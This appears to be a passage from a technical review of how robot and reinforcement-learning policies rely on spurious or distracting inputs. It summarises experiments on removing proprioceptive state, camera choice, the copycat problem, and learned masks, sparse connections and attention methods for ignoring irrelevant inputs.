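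If the policies with all 64 inputs had learned harmful spurious correlations involving the other 43 or more, removing those inputs should have produced a larger gain. Perhaps the policies had not learned any, because many of the extra inputs carried accurate information about the body. For example, the positions of the feet relative to the body follow from the joint angles by geometry, so they are redundant rather than distracting. These relations also held in the unseen conditions, so testing there would not have revealed whether a policy relied on one.

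Yu and colleagues also trained policies on only the five lower-ranked types of input. These robots reached just 11.7% of the forward speed of robots with every input when trotting, and 5.9% when bounding. For getting up, the best policy of this kind did about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often. The lower-ranked inputs therefore contained enough information to replace the higher-ranked ones for that skill.

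The ranking excluded a clock signal that the trotting and bounding policies received, which marks the robot's place in its stride. When Yu and colleagues included it in the analysis, it accounted for 28% of the total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of sensor. Without it, the robots did not learn a regular gait. Agents in Sonic could use the on-screen timer to memorise levels, but these robots need the clock because the same rhythm is useful wherever they run.

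The clock may also explain why foot contact ranked so low. In a steady gait on firm ground, the time within the stride largely determines which feet are down, so the robot has little need to sense contact. Yu and colleagues note that they did not test soft, muddy or loose ground, where a foot may land early or slip and the clock would no longer reliably indicate contact. A designer who removed the contact sensors because of this ranking might have to put them back for a robot that walks on sand.

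## Removing inputs from robot policies trained on demonstrations

Robot arms allow the cleanest tests of removing one input, because researchers can train two policies on the same demonstrations and give only one of them the input. These policies learn to copy experts rather than maximise reward.

Whether a finding applies to reinforcement learning depends on whether the spurious correlation causes failures during training. A reinforcement-learning agent would probably unlearn a habit that fails in the training conditions, such as relying on the brake indicator. But it would not lose reward for a habit that works there, such as closing the hand at a certain height above the floor when every demonstration uses the same table.

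### The previous action as a shortcut

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can make an imitator worse by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in five tasks. Two were simulated control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and three were Atari games, where the previous action appeared on the screen as a small number. The comparison policies had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the previous action in the control problems and the ordinary screen, without the number, in the games.

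With enough demonstrations, the policies that did not receive the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward. The policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the previous action predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings better than those without it, but scored lower when they played.

Suppose a recorded driver alternates between accelerating for 50 steps and braking for 50 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver at 49 of every 50 steps, which is 98% accuracy on the recordings. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes.

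The previous action helped the Karel agents because their four perceptions left out something they needed, and because they learned from reward. A Karel agent that only repeated its last action would have walked into a wall and received no reward, so training would have corrected it. The Pong policies already received two consecutive frames, which show where the ball is going, so the previous action gave them little except an action to copy.

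A further experiment, with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), supports this explanation. GAIL also learns from demonstrations, but its policy acts in the environment during training, and a second network scores how closely the policy's behaviour resembles the expert's. On Hopper, removing the previous action from the policy's input did not significantly change GAIL's results.

De Haan and colleagues also used reward to decide which inputs to drop. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so it could act on any subset. They then tried different subsets in the environment and used the returns to estimate which inputs helped. On MountainCar and Hopper, this method correctly discarded the previous action within tens of episodes. A statistical analysis of the MountainCar recordings alone had failed to identify the right inputs.

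Removing the previous action may not be enough if the policy can work it out from past observations. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in which policies given the car's recent positions predicted the recorded actions better than policies without them. However, the policies with this history drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

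In newer policies, each action can depend too little on the one before, which is the opposite of the copycat problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous one. Conventional policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, were more predictable than the experts, as expected of copycats. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise, were much less predictable than the experts. Torne and colleagues then trained diffusion policies to output their past actions along with their future ones. This made a long history useful, and these policies did over 30% better on average than diffusion policies without a long history. Removing the history would have avoided the copycat problem but lost this improvement.

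### A robot arm at a new table

Most robot policies also receive the proprioceptive state, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles and hand position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested what happens without it. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on 300 demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it in a holder. Such a model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and π0 had already trained on data from many robots. The table was always 80 cm high, and the holder always stood in the same place.

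The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials at each table height. All the policies also had an overhead camera.

| Wrist cameras | Proprioceptive state | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal | Included | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| One normal | Included, with the height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One normal | Included, with random noise added to the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
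| One normal | Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Two wide-angle | Removed | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative. Adding 8 cm to the height reading at the 72 cm table gives a hand just above the table the same reading as in training. With this shift and the camera images unchanged, the policy succeeded every time. This suggests that input shift in the height reading caused the failures.

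Even with the control, the success rates alone do not show whether the policy had also learned a false link. Adding 8 cm brings the reading back into its familiar range, but it also restores the old relation between the reading and the right action. Recording where the hand closes could help distinguish the two explanations. If it closed 8 cm above the lower table, where the pen used to be, a false link would be the better explanation. If it moved normally down to the old table height and erratically below it, unfamiliar values would be more likely.

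Because the holder's position was fixed, like the coin's in CoinRun, a policy could also learn to release the pen at certain coordinates without locating the holder. When the researchers moved the holder by 5 or 10 cm, the policy with the proprioceptive state never succeeded. Policies without the state succeeded in 27% of trials with the normal wrist camera and 58% with the wide-angle cameras.

Across the real-world tasks, removing the proprioceptive state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. The tasks with horizontal shifts included folding a shirt, where success rose from 18% to 83%, and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, where it rose from 12% to 78%. The result does not depend on π0, because two other architectures gave similar results on the pen task:

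| Policy | New heights, with → without state | Horizontal shifts, with → without state |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 98% | 0% → 58% |
| ACT (a transformer that predicts short sequences of actions) | 0% → 93% | 8% → 52% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% → 87% | 0% → 53% |

Removing the proprioceptive state had little effect on success rates in the training conditions. Success stayed at 100% in three of the five real-world tasks and changed by about three percentage points in the other two. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, π0 averaged 94.5% without the state and 93.8% with it.

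Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve height generalisation without removing the input. With wide-angle cameras, adding noise of up to 5 cm to the height reading in training gave a success rate of 0.633, compared with 0.983 for removal. Collecting demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm gave only 0.117. But this is a hard test of varied data, because both test heights, 72 and 90 cm, lay outside that range. Demonstrations at heights from 70 to 92 cm might have worked much better.

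### What has to replace the missing input

Deleting the proprioceptive state worked only when the policy's actions were relative hand movements, such as "2 cm down". With three other kinds of action, the success rate stayed at 100% in the training conditions but was zero at new heights and after horizontal shifts.

Absolute hand positions fail because the policy has to output the actual height at which to grasp. If the wrist camera's view of the pen is the same as in training, the policy will tend to output the old height. Absolute joint angles have the same problem. Relative joint angles fail for a less obvious reason. The movement of the hand is

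Δp = f(Δθ, θ),

where Δθ is the change in the joint angles and θ is the arm's current posture. Reaching a lower table requires a different posture, so a joint change that moved the hand straight down in training now moves it somewhere else. A policy that cannot observe θ cannot correct for this. With relative hand movements, the robot's controller does the conversion, and the same image calls for the same action at any height.

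The cameras also have to show everything the task requires. Zhao and colleagues varied the cameras for the pen task, always without the proprioceptive state:

| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | New heights | Horizontal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.217 | 0.133 |
| One normal | Yes | 0.867 | 0.267 |
| Two normal | Yes | 0.920 | 0.400 |
| One wide-angle | Yes | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Two wide-angle | Yes | 0.983 | 0.583 |
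| Two wide-angle | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Small differences in this comparison may mean little, because the policy with one normal wrist camera scored 0.867 at new heights here but 0.783 (47 out of 60) in the earlier test. But the overall trend is clear, and it also appears on other robots. In *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), policies with an ordinary, narrow camera improved from 0.15 to 0.45 at hanging up a decorative knot when they received the proprioceptive state. Policies with a fisheye camera scored 0.50 without it. The state supplied some of the information that the narrow camera missed.

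### Removing the overhead camera

The last row of the camera table shows a second successful deletion. Without the overhead camera, the policy coped with every horizontal shift in the test, so Zhao and colleagues tried larger changes:

| Change | With overhead camera | Without overhead camera |
|---|---|---|
| Table at 100 cm | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pen holder twice as tall | 0.467 | 0.867 |
| Pen holder moved 20 cm | 0 | 0.800 |

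Wrist cameras work like Karel's local view. They move with the hand, so once the hand is near the holder, their images look much as they did in training. A fixed overhead camera's image changes whenever the table or the holder moves. This is input shift, but a spurious correlation could also contribute, because the holder was always in the same place in the overhead image during training.

*Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that the choice of camera also matters in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube with either a camera on the hand or a fixed camera, then changed the table's height, its texture or the other objects on it. They used DrQ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which the expert also supplies the right actions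 for situations the policy itself reaches.

| Training method | Hand camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 92.2% | 64.4% |
| DrQ | 94.7% | 46.6% |

The gap is larger for DrQ partly because the fixed-camera agent made little progress even in training when there were other objects on the table. The hand-camera policies usually succeeded at new table heights even though they also received the hand's position, so a proprioceptive state does not always cause the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. Perhaps it did less harm here because DAgger and DrQ both train on situations that the policy itself creates, which may be more varied than an expert's recordings.

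Hsu and colleagues then tested removing a camera in reinforcement learning on six other tasks, placing objects in positions outside the training range. Agents with only the hand camera averaged 69.6% success, and agents with both cameras averaged 67.4%. The averages were similar, but adding the fixed camera had opposite effects on different tasks. It clearly lowered success at pressing a button and inserting a peg, where the hand camera showed enough to do the task. In two tasks where the target started out of the hand camera's view, agents with both cameras did far better than agents with either one alone.

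The best agents, which averaged 84.4%, kept both cameras but had a penalty on the amount of information that passed from the fixed camera's image to the rest of the network. They could still use the fixed camera to find a target, but the penalty discouraged them from using details that did not help predict the return.

### When the proprioceptive state helps

In the main tests by Zhao and colleagues, the proprioceptive state clearly hurt performance only when conditions changed. With less training data, it also hurt performance in familiar conditions. When the researchers cut pen demonstrations from 300 to as few as 50, policies with the state succeeded less often, while those without it did much better. The researchers also adapted shirt-folding policies to a second robot, using 100 new demonstrations. After 5,000 training steps, the success rate was 33% with the state and 70% without it.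 After 10,000 steps, the rates were 77% and 97%.

*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also found that proprioceptive input lowered performance in ordinary tests. Across eight simulated tasks, policies averaged 72.6% success with only camera images and 62.8% when they also received the proprioceptive state.

To find out when the harm occurred, Lu and colleagues had an image-only policy assemble an object and replaced its actions, for ten steps at a time, with those of a policy that had both inputs. The replacements made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but they lowered success when it was changing from one movement to another, for example to locate a part.

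Their explanation is that the proprioceptive state is easier to learn from. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change, but the state contains the width of its opening as a single number. The network quickly reduces its training error by using that number, which leaves too little error to teach the visual part much. The state does not contain the object's position, so the policy does badly when it has to find the object.

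Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, report nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned π0.5, the successor to π0, on 45 simulated kitchen tasks and fed the proprioceptive state into the network in five ways. The average success rate was 54.6% without the state and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the largest gain was statistically significant.

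A short history of state readings helped more on 20 longer tasks. When the state went directly to the part of the network that generates actions, the success rate was 28.2% with one reading and 39.0% with the eight most recent readings. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about recent movement. Much longer histories worsened performance, especially in tasks such as turning knobs. Most of these results come from a single training run.

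The two groups tested different conditions. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the gripper always started from the same position, so the policy may have used the proprioceptive state to track progress through the task. The kitchen tasks had varied scenes and starting positions, which would make the state a less reliable measure of progress. Prior training on other robots does not by itself explain the difference, because Lu and colleagues saw the same harm when they fine-tuned Octo, another pretrained model. The kitchen tests also included no deliberate change such as a higher table, so their results do not contradict those on the pen task.

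Some models hardly use the proprioceptive state they receive. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) corrupted this state for various models in simulation. π0.5's first action changed no more than it normally varies at random, and π0's success rate fell only slightly. The success rate of X-VLA, which outputs absolute hand positions, fell by about 20 percentage points. The small effect on π0 contrasts with its complete failure at the new tables, so how much a model relies on the state probably depends on the fine-tuning demonstrations as well as its architecture.

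A robot still needs to measure its proprioceptive state even if its policy ignores it. The robot succeeded in 96% of trials when the most severe noise affected only the readings sent to the OpenVLA-OFT model. Success fell to 47% when the same noise also affected the controller that carries out the movements.

### Repairing the input instead of deleting it

If the proprioceptive state harms a policy because the policy relies on it too much, weakening that reliance might work better than removing the state. Lu and colleagues reduced the training updates to the part of the network that processes the state by multiplying them by λ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the estimated probability that the robot is changing from one movement to another and λ sets the overall strength. Average success on the eight tasks rose to 80.7%, compared with 72.6% for policies without the state. Randomly hiding the state during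 training gave 73.3%, about the same as removing it.

Random hiding worked much better in *SLA* (2026), which fine-tuned a robot model on 50 simulated tasks and varied how often the proprioceptive state was hidden during training. The tests used either clean scenes like those in training or randomised scenes.

| Share of training samples without the state | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
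| 0% | 55.5% | 20.7% |
| 25% | 86.0% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 41.3% |
| 75% | 72.1% | 51.6% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 50.9% |

Removing the state 25% of the time worked best, and always removing it worked better than always including it. The dip at 50% is hard to explain and may reflect variation between training runs, so 25% may not be the best rate for other robots.

Another repair is to change what the readings mean. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested a real robot that slides along rails in front of shop shelves and stands bottles upright. They encoded its position on the rails in three ways:

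| Rail position given to the policy | Actions along the rails | Familiar conditions | New positions and bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| None | Relative to the current position | 20% | 20% |
| Relative to the start of the episode | Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |

Measuring from the start of the episode gives the same readings for the same movement at any shelf, so it removes most of the input shift while still recording how far the robot has moved. But the actions changed along with the input. Zhao and colleagues had found that absolute actions alone prevented generalisation, so the failure in the first row may not be due to the input. Measuring from the start of the episode also had a much smaller advantage over deletion in new conditions than in familiar ones.

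Kuang, You and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Adapt Your Body*, that repairing an input works better than removing it. They attribute the harm to input shift, measure how far the readings during the robot's own attempts differ from those in the demonstrations, and add noise in proportion to the difference. However, they withdrew the paper a day after posting it, with the comment "Need further modification", so it adds little evidence.

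More varied demonstrations can also remove the spurious correlation itself. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, studied a humanoid robot that had to pick up an apple with the nearer hand. From some starting poses, it reached with its right hand even when the apple was on the left. In the original demonstrations, the robot had started in one of two poses, depending on where the apple was. Training on a new set of about the same size, which used eight poses and placed the apple equally often on the left and right for each, made the policy much more reliable. Adding demonstrations near one pose where the policy often failed raised its success rate there from 30% to 75%. Removing the proprioceptive state from the policy's inputs might not have removed the cue, because the starting pose also changes the camera images.

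In *Adapt3R* (2025), removing the proprioceptive state clearly harmed generalisation to new camera positions. The policies observe the scene as a cloud of 3D points measured relative to the robot's hand, and the state seemed redundant because the hand's position already determined the points' coordinates. In the original conditions, an ACT policy succeeded in 91.6% of trials without the state and 91.2% with it. After a large change in the cameras' position, it succeeded in 45.2% without the state and 76.0% with it.

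## Networks that learn which inputs to ignore

A racing driver needs the mirror only at certain moments of a lap. Removing the mirror view from a policy's inputs for the whole task deprives the policy of it at those moments, but keeping it lets the policy learn spurious correlations between reward and what the mirror shows during the rest of the lap.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, describe the same difficulty for networks that predict how objects will move. Two billiard balls affect each other's next position only when they are about to collide. A fixed list of which balls can affect which has to include every pair that might ever collide, which is usually every pair, but a new list for each moment can be very short.

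### Masks over pixels

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023), in *MaDi*, put a small network, the Masker, in front of the policy. The Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of each frame. If s is the observation and M(s) is the mask, the policy receives

M(s) ⊙ s,

where ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. A pixel with a mask value near 0 turns almost black, while one with a value near 1 hardly changes. The Masker increases the agent's number of parameters by only about 0.2%.

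Nobody labels the important pixels, so the Masker has to learn from reward alone. MaDi builds on SAC, whose critic estimates the return Q that will follow an action. The critic's loss is roughly the squared difference between this estimate and a target, which consists of the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action:

L_Q = [Q(M(s) ⊙ s, a) − (r + γ·Q(M(s′) ⊙ s′, a′))]².

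The same loss trains the Masker. If the mask hides the pole in a balancing task, the critic can't estimate the return well, so the loss rises and training makes the pole visible again. The loss doesn't train the Masker to either hide or show a background that never changes, because the critic makes the same estimates either way.

Grooten and colleagues therefore blended a random photograph x into many of the training images o:

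o′ = 0.5·o + 0.5·x.

The background now differs each time the same moment comes up in training, although the correct return estimate stays the same. Hiding the background gives the critic a steadier input and so reduces its loss.

The agents trained for 500,000 steps on six simulated control tasks with a plain background. During testing, videos played in the background, and the hard version also removed the floor. The table gives average returns on the hard version over five training runs.

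| Training images | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 175 | 183 |
| Blended with photographs | 481 | 664 |

The photographs alone added 306 points, while the mask alone added only 8. The effect of adding the mask to an agent trained with photographs varied between tasks. It raised the return from 327 to 758 at catching a ball in a cup, but lowered it slightly at walking, from 526 to 504. With easier videos and the floor still visible, the mask made little difference (863 compared with 845).

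In a test on a real robot arm, a camera on the arm had to approach a red dot on a monitor. When videos played behind the dot, the agent with the mask received a reward of 0.74 per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 for a similar agent without it. The agent with the mask had received 1.95 without the videos, so its reward still fell by more than half when they played.

All these tests measure protection against input shift. The videos appeared only during testing, so no agent could have learned to link them to reward. If the critic had learned to rely on a false cue such as the dashboard light, hiding the light would have increased the critic's loss, and the Masker would probably have kept it visible.

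Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value in a given state, with all the others fixed, without changing the best policy or its expected return. A pixel can therefore matter at one moment and not at the next. However, the definition covers only one pixel at a time, and a policy might work without either of two neighbouring pixels but not without both. Training partly avoids this problem because the critic's loss depends on the whole mask. A later method for robot arms, *DeGuV* (2025), also trains its mask by reducing the critic's error, but uses depth information to guide the mask.

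### Relying on salient pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used masks only during training. Their method, SGQN, trains the critic to depend on the pixels that already affect it most:

1. Calculate a saliency map for the critic's estimate Q(s, a).
2. Make a mask M_ρ that keeps only the most salient pixels, often the top 2 to 5%.
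3. Penalise the critic if hiding the other pixels changes its estimate. This consistency loss is L_C = [Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M_ρ, a)]², and the critic's total loss is L_Q + λ·L_C, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Blend a photograph into the image and train the network to predict M_ρ from the result. The prediction loss, L_SL, is the cross-entropy between the predicted mask and M_ρ, which is small when they agree.

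The prediction task trains the part of the network that processes images to recognise important areas against any background. Bertoin and colleagues tested each loss separately on five control tasks, again with videos that appeared only at test:

| Agent | Training conditions | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with prediction loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
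| SGQN (both losses) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The best competing method in the comparison averaged 468 with the hard videos. The prediction loss alone raised SAC's return on the hard videos by 249 points, but it raised the training return by 397, so the gap between the two returns widened from 417 to 565. Adding the consistency loss then doubled the return on the hard videos and barely changed the training return. Better learning of the task can't explain that second improvement, so the consistency loss made the agents less sensitive to the change of background.

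SGQN depends on reasonably good early saliency maps. If the critic already relied on the dashboard light, the light would be among the salient pixels and the consistency loss would strengthen the false link. The share of pixels to keep also has to suit the task. In the runs for *MaDi*, SGQN scored 592 on the "finger spin" task with easy videos, whereas Bertoin and colleagues report 956. Grooten and colleagues describe SGQN as sensitive to the share of pixels kept, which may explain part of the difference.

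### Moving connections away from noise

Many robots receive a list of sensor readings instead of an image. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues added random numbers to such lists to test whether a network could find the real readings (*Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). If a share n of all inputs is noise, a robot with d real inputs receives d/(1 − n) inputs in total. With 99% noise, the simulated Humanoid robot receives 37,600 inputs, of which 376 are real.

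The method, ANF, changes only the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the network:

1. Before training, it removes 80% of these connections at random.
2. Every 1,000 steps, it drops the 5% of the remaining connections that have the smallest weights.
3. It then adds the same number of new connections at random.

Connections to useful inputs tend to gain weight and survive, while connections to noise tend to stay weak. Over time, the useful inputs gain connections and the noise inputs lose them.

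When noise made up 90% of the inputs on Humanoid, TD3, a successor to DDPG, reached a return of 817 after a million steps. With ANF it reached 4,968. On HalfCheetah, which has 17 real inputs, TD3 alone reached 9,453, and TD3 with ANF reached 11,086. A version of ANF that also removed most of the connections deeper in the network scored 4,806 on Humanoid, with about 52,000 parameters in the policy network instead of just over a million.

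Part of the benefit came simply from having fewer connections. On Humanoid, a network that kept the same random 20% of its connections throughout training beat the fully connected one, though it did much worse than ANF. ANF kept its advantage when the noise had the same distribution as the real readings, although returns fell considerably.

ANF can adapt if different inputs become useful. When Grooten and colleagues shuffled the order of the inputs every million steps, ANF recovered faster than the fully connected networks. But ANF moves connections gradually, so it can't ignore the mirror on one straight and use it on the next.

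These experiments measure how distracting inputs interfere with learning, since training and evaluation used the same kind of noise. The noise was also independent of the reward, whereas a dashboard light that came on before every corner would probably gain strong connections and keep them.

### Putting a price on information

A designer can also limit how much information reaches the policy without specifying which inputs should supply it. An information bottleneck encodes the observation S as an internal variable Z, from which the policy chooses the action A. Training minimises

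β·I(S; Z) − I(Z; A),

where the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and β sets the price of information. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, argue that this suits reinforcement learning because an agent observes little variety early in training, which makes spurious correlations more likely. In practice they replace the first term with β·KL[p(z|s) ‖ q(z)], which measures how far the encoding of an observation departs from a fixed distribution q. They tested PPO agents in a grid world with a new layout in every episode. Agents with the bottleneck, which used its random noise only in part of each update, solved 43% of layouts with two rooms and 21% of those with three. The other agents solved less than 3% and none. However, a bottleneck has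 no reason to prefer the right cue over a false one if the two always coincide. If the dashboard light comes on exactly when the car should brake, then "the light is on" and "the car should brake" contain the same single bit and have the same price.

The details of the penalty matter. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) also rewards the agent for visiting states that its internal model can predict, and achieves about five times the return of a standard bottleneck that uses the same number of bits. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, apply a penalty directly to a pixel mask m. They replace the hidden part of the image x with random noise ε, so the network receives

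x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ ε,

and minimise L_task + λ·‖m‖₁. The second term is λ times the sum of the mask values, so every visible pixel has a cost. This gives the mask a reason to hide even a constant background, which MaDi's loss does not.

The main test used imitation learning. The network first learned to process images from recordings of a simulated running robot with distracting backgrounds, then learned to copy the recorded actions. With expert recordings, the average return over three levels of distraction was 106.0 with the pixel mask, 56.6 with a standard bottleneck later in the network, and 24.7 with neither. With recordings of a less skilled policy and the most distracting background, the mask gave no benefit. A penalty on visible pixels could also favour a false cue, since a dashboard light takes up much less of the image than the road.

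### Masks around objects

Choosing which pixels to keep is simpler in video games, because most of what matters is a distinct object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) presents OCCAM, which uses a program to detect the objects in each frame instead of learning a mask. The program draws a box around each object and blacks out everything else. "Object masks" keep the picture inside the boxes, "binary masks" fill the boxes with white, and "planes" put each kind of object in a separate black-and-white image.

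Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original Atari games for 40 million frames, with three runs per setting, then tested them on altered games. The table gives some scores on the original and altered games.

| Game and change | Full image | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: players recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| River Raid: new colours | 7849 → 393 | 7939 → 7674 | 8077 → 8179 | 7954 → 7995 |
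| Pong: lazy opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7849 → 6689 | 7939 → 2904 | 8077 → 2705 | 7954 → 2932 |

The masks helped most when only the colours changed. Binary masks and planes contain no colour, so recolouring an object doesn't change the policy's input as long as the program still detects the object. This protects against input shift, but it is little evidence about whether masks reduce reliance on spurious correlations.

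Pong is harder to explain because the masks left the opponent's paddle visible. Agents could still have used it to locate the ball, but they relied on it much less than agents with the full image. The format of the input also mattered, since scores fell from 21 to −21 for agents that received the objects as a list of positions and other properties. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour nearby pixels, which makes the ball an easier cue because it bounces off the agent's own paddle. They did not test this separately. The results are also very uncertain because there were only three runs, and the 95% interval for binary masks against the lazy opponent is −2 to 20.

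In River Raid, the agent flies a jet along a river. The riverbanks are not objects, so the masks hid them. Agents with masked images still scored as well as those with the full image, because they could memorise the river's course by playing it repeatedly. Hiding the banks made them depend on this memorised route, so they lost almost two thirds of their score when the river became straight, while agents that could see the banks lost about 15%.

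Agents with masks also failed to generalise to new maze layouts in Ms. Pac-Man. Every type of agent, including those that did best in the original maze, lost more than 80% of its score in mazes from later levels.

Masking the background may bring little benefit when it contains nothing distracting. *Segment to Focus* (2026) tested masks that separate objects from the background in models that infer actions from video. On all four tasks in a benchmark with distractors, these models beat every competing method that had no action labels. On another benchmark, which had no distractors, they only tied with the strongest baseline.

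### Attention with closed connections

Horsch and colleagues build the selection into the policy network. A convolutional network first turns the screen into tokens, each of which is a list of numbers describing one area and its position. An attention layer then lets the tokens exchange information:

1. For each token i, the layer calculates three further lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
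2. It scores the relevance of token j to token i by multiplying the query and the key, qᵢ·kⱼ.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), where d is the length of the keys.
4. It updates token i with the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·vⱼ.

The exponential is never zero, so every area of the screen influences every other at least slightly. Deleting the small weights after training is unreliable because, as Lei and colleagues point out, a network can predict well while giving large weights to irrelevant tokens. A cut-off may keep those weights and delete a connection that matters.

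Horsch and colleagues instead train the network with connections that can close completely. For each pair of tokens, the network draws Mᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the connection is open and 0 if it is closed. The probability that it is open is

P(Mᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, b is a constant, and q′ and k′ are a separate set of queries and keys for this purpose. A closed connection has a weight of exactly zero. The tokens depend on the current screen, so the network can open a connection at one moment and close it at the next.

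Closing the direct connection between two tokens may not separate them, because information can still travel through a third. Horsch and colleagues therefore adapt a method from Lei and colleagues that counts complete paths through the network. For two layers with masks M¹ and M², the number of paths from each input token to each final token is

A = (M² + I)·(M¹ + I).

The identity matrix I accounts for each token also carrying its own content forward. A last step combines the final tokens into one output, and its mask determines which paths reach the policy.

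The share of open paths does not measure how much of the screen the policy uses. For example, a network might have three tokens. Token 2 receives information from token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 receives information from token 2 in the second. All other connections are closed, and the output uses only token 3. Only three of the 48 possible paths are then open (about 6%), but there is one from each input token, so all three tokens can affect the action.

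During training, an additional loss controls this share:

L_mask = (α − |A_out|/μ)²,

where |A_out| is the number of open paths that reach the output and μ is the largest possible number. Horsch and colleagues set α = 0.05, so the loss is lowest when 5% of paths are open. Lei and colleagues had instead let training close as many paths as it could without making predictions too inaccurate. Fixing the share is simpler, but nobody knows in advance which value suits a new task.

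### Whether the mask itself generalises

Horsch and colleagues argue that pixel masks have a basic weakness. A network such as the Masker calculates the mask from the entire screen,

M(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

so unfamiliar scenery anywhere on a new level can change what it hides. If it then hides an enemy, even a policy that would have responded correctly will fail. The mask therefore has to generalise as well as the policy does. *Masked IRL* (2025), on learning rewards from demonstrations, raises a related concern about setting irrelevant inputs to zero, because one error in the mask discards a useful input completely. Its alternative is to leave the inputs in place and penalise the model if changing a supposedly irrelevant one affects its output.

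In the first layer of sparse attention, each decision to open or close a connection, M(xᵢ, xⱼ), depends only on the two tokens it connects. If the same two objects appear in the same places on a new level, the network should treat the connection between them the same way, whatever else is on the screen. Tokens in later layers can contain information from many areas of the screen, but they contain less of it if most earlier connections are closed. This protection is incomplete because the convolutional network that produces the tokens can also respond badly to unfamiliar textures.

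Horsch and colleagues tested the idea on 10 Procgen games, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and 10 runs per agent. The table gives average returns on the training levels and then on unseen levels.

| Game | Convolutional | Attention | Attention with pixel mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 → 2.19 | 5.33 → 3.85 | 6.81 → 4.86 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 9.73 → 2.35 | 14.42 → 11.32 | 15.75 → 11.96 | 26.51 → 21.61 |
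| Maze | 9.26 → 4.69 | 5.78 → 4.88 | 6.34 → 4.49 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| CoinRun | 9.78 → 8.92 | 9.68 → 8.42 | 9.32 → 8.21 | 9.51 → 8.84 |
| Leaper | 4.11 → 3.71 | 9.74 → 8.88 | 9.04 → 8.39 | 9.75 → 9.11 |

Sparse attention had the highest return on unseen levels in nine of the ten games. In the tenth, CoinRun, the plain convolutional network did about equally well. Compared with ordinary attention, the pixel mask raised the return on unseen levels in four games and lowered it in six.

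These results are consistent with the argument about generalisation but do not prove it. The agents with a pixel mask apparently trained without blended photographs, and MaDi's mask had hardly helped without them. The varied backgrounds in the 200 levels may partly replace the photographs by training the mask to hide scenery. A fairer comparison would add the photographs to every agent's training.

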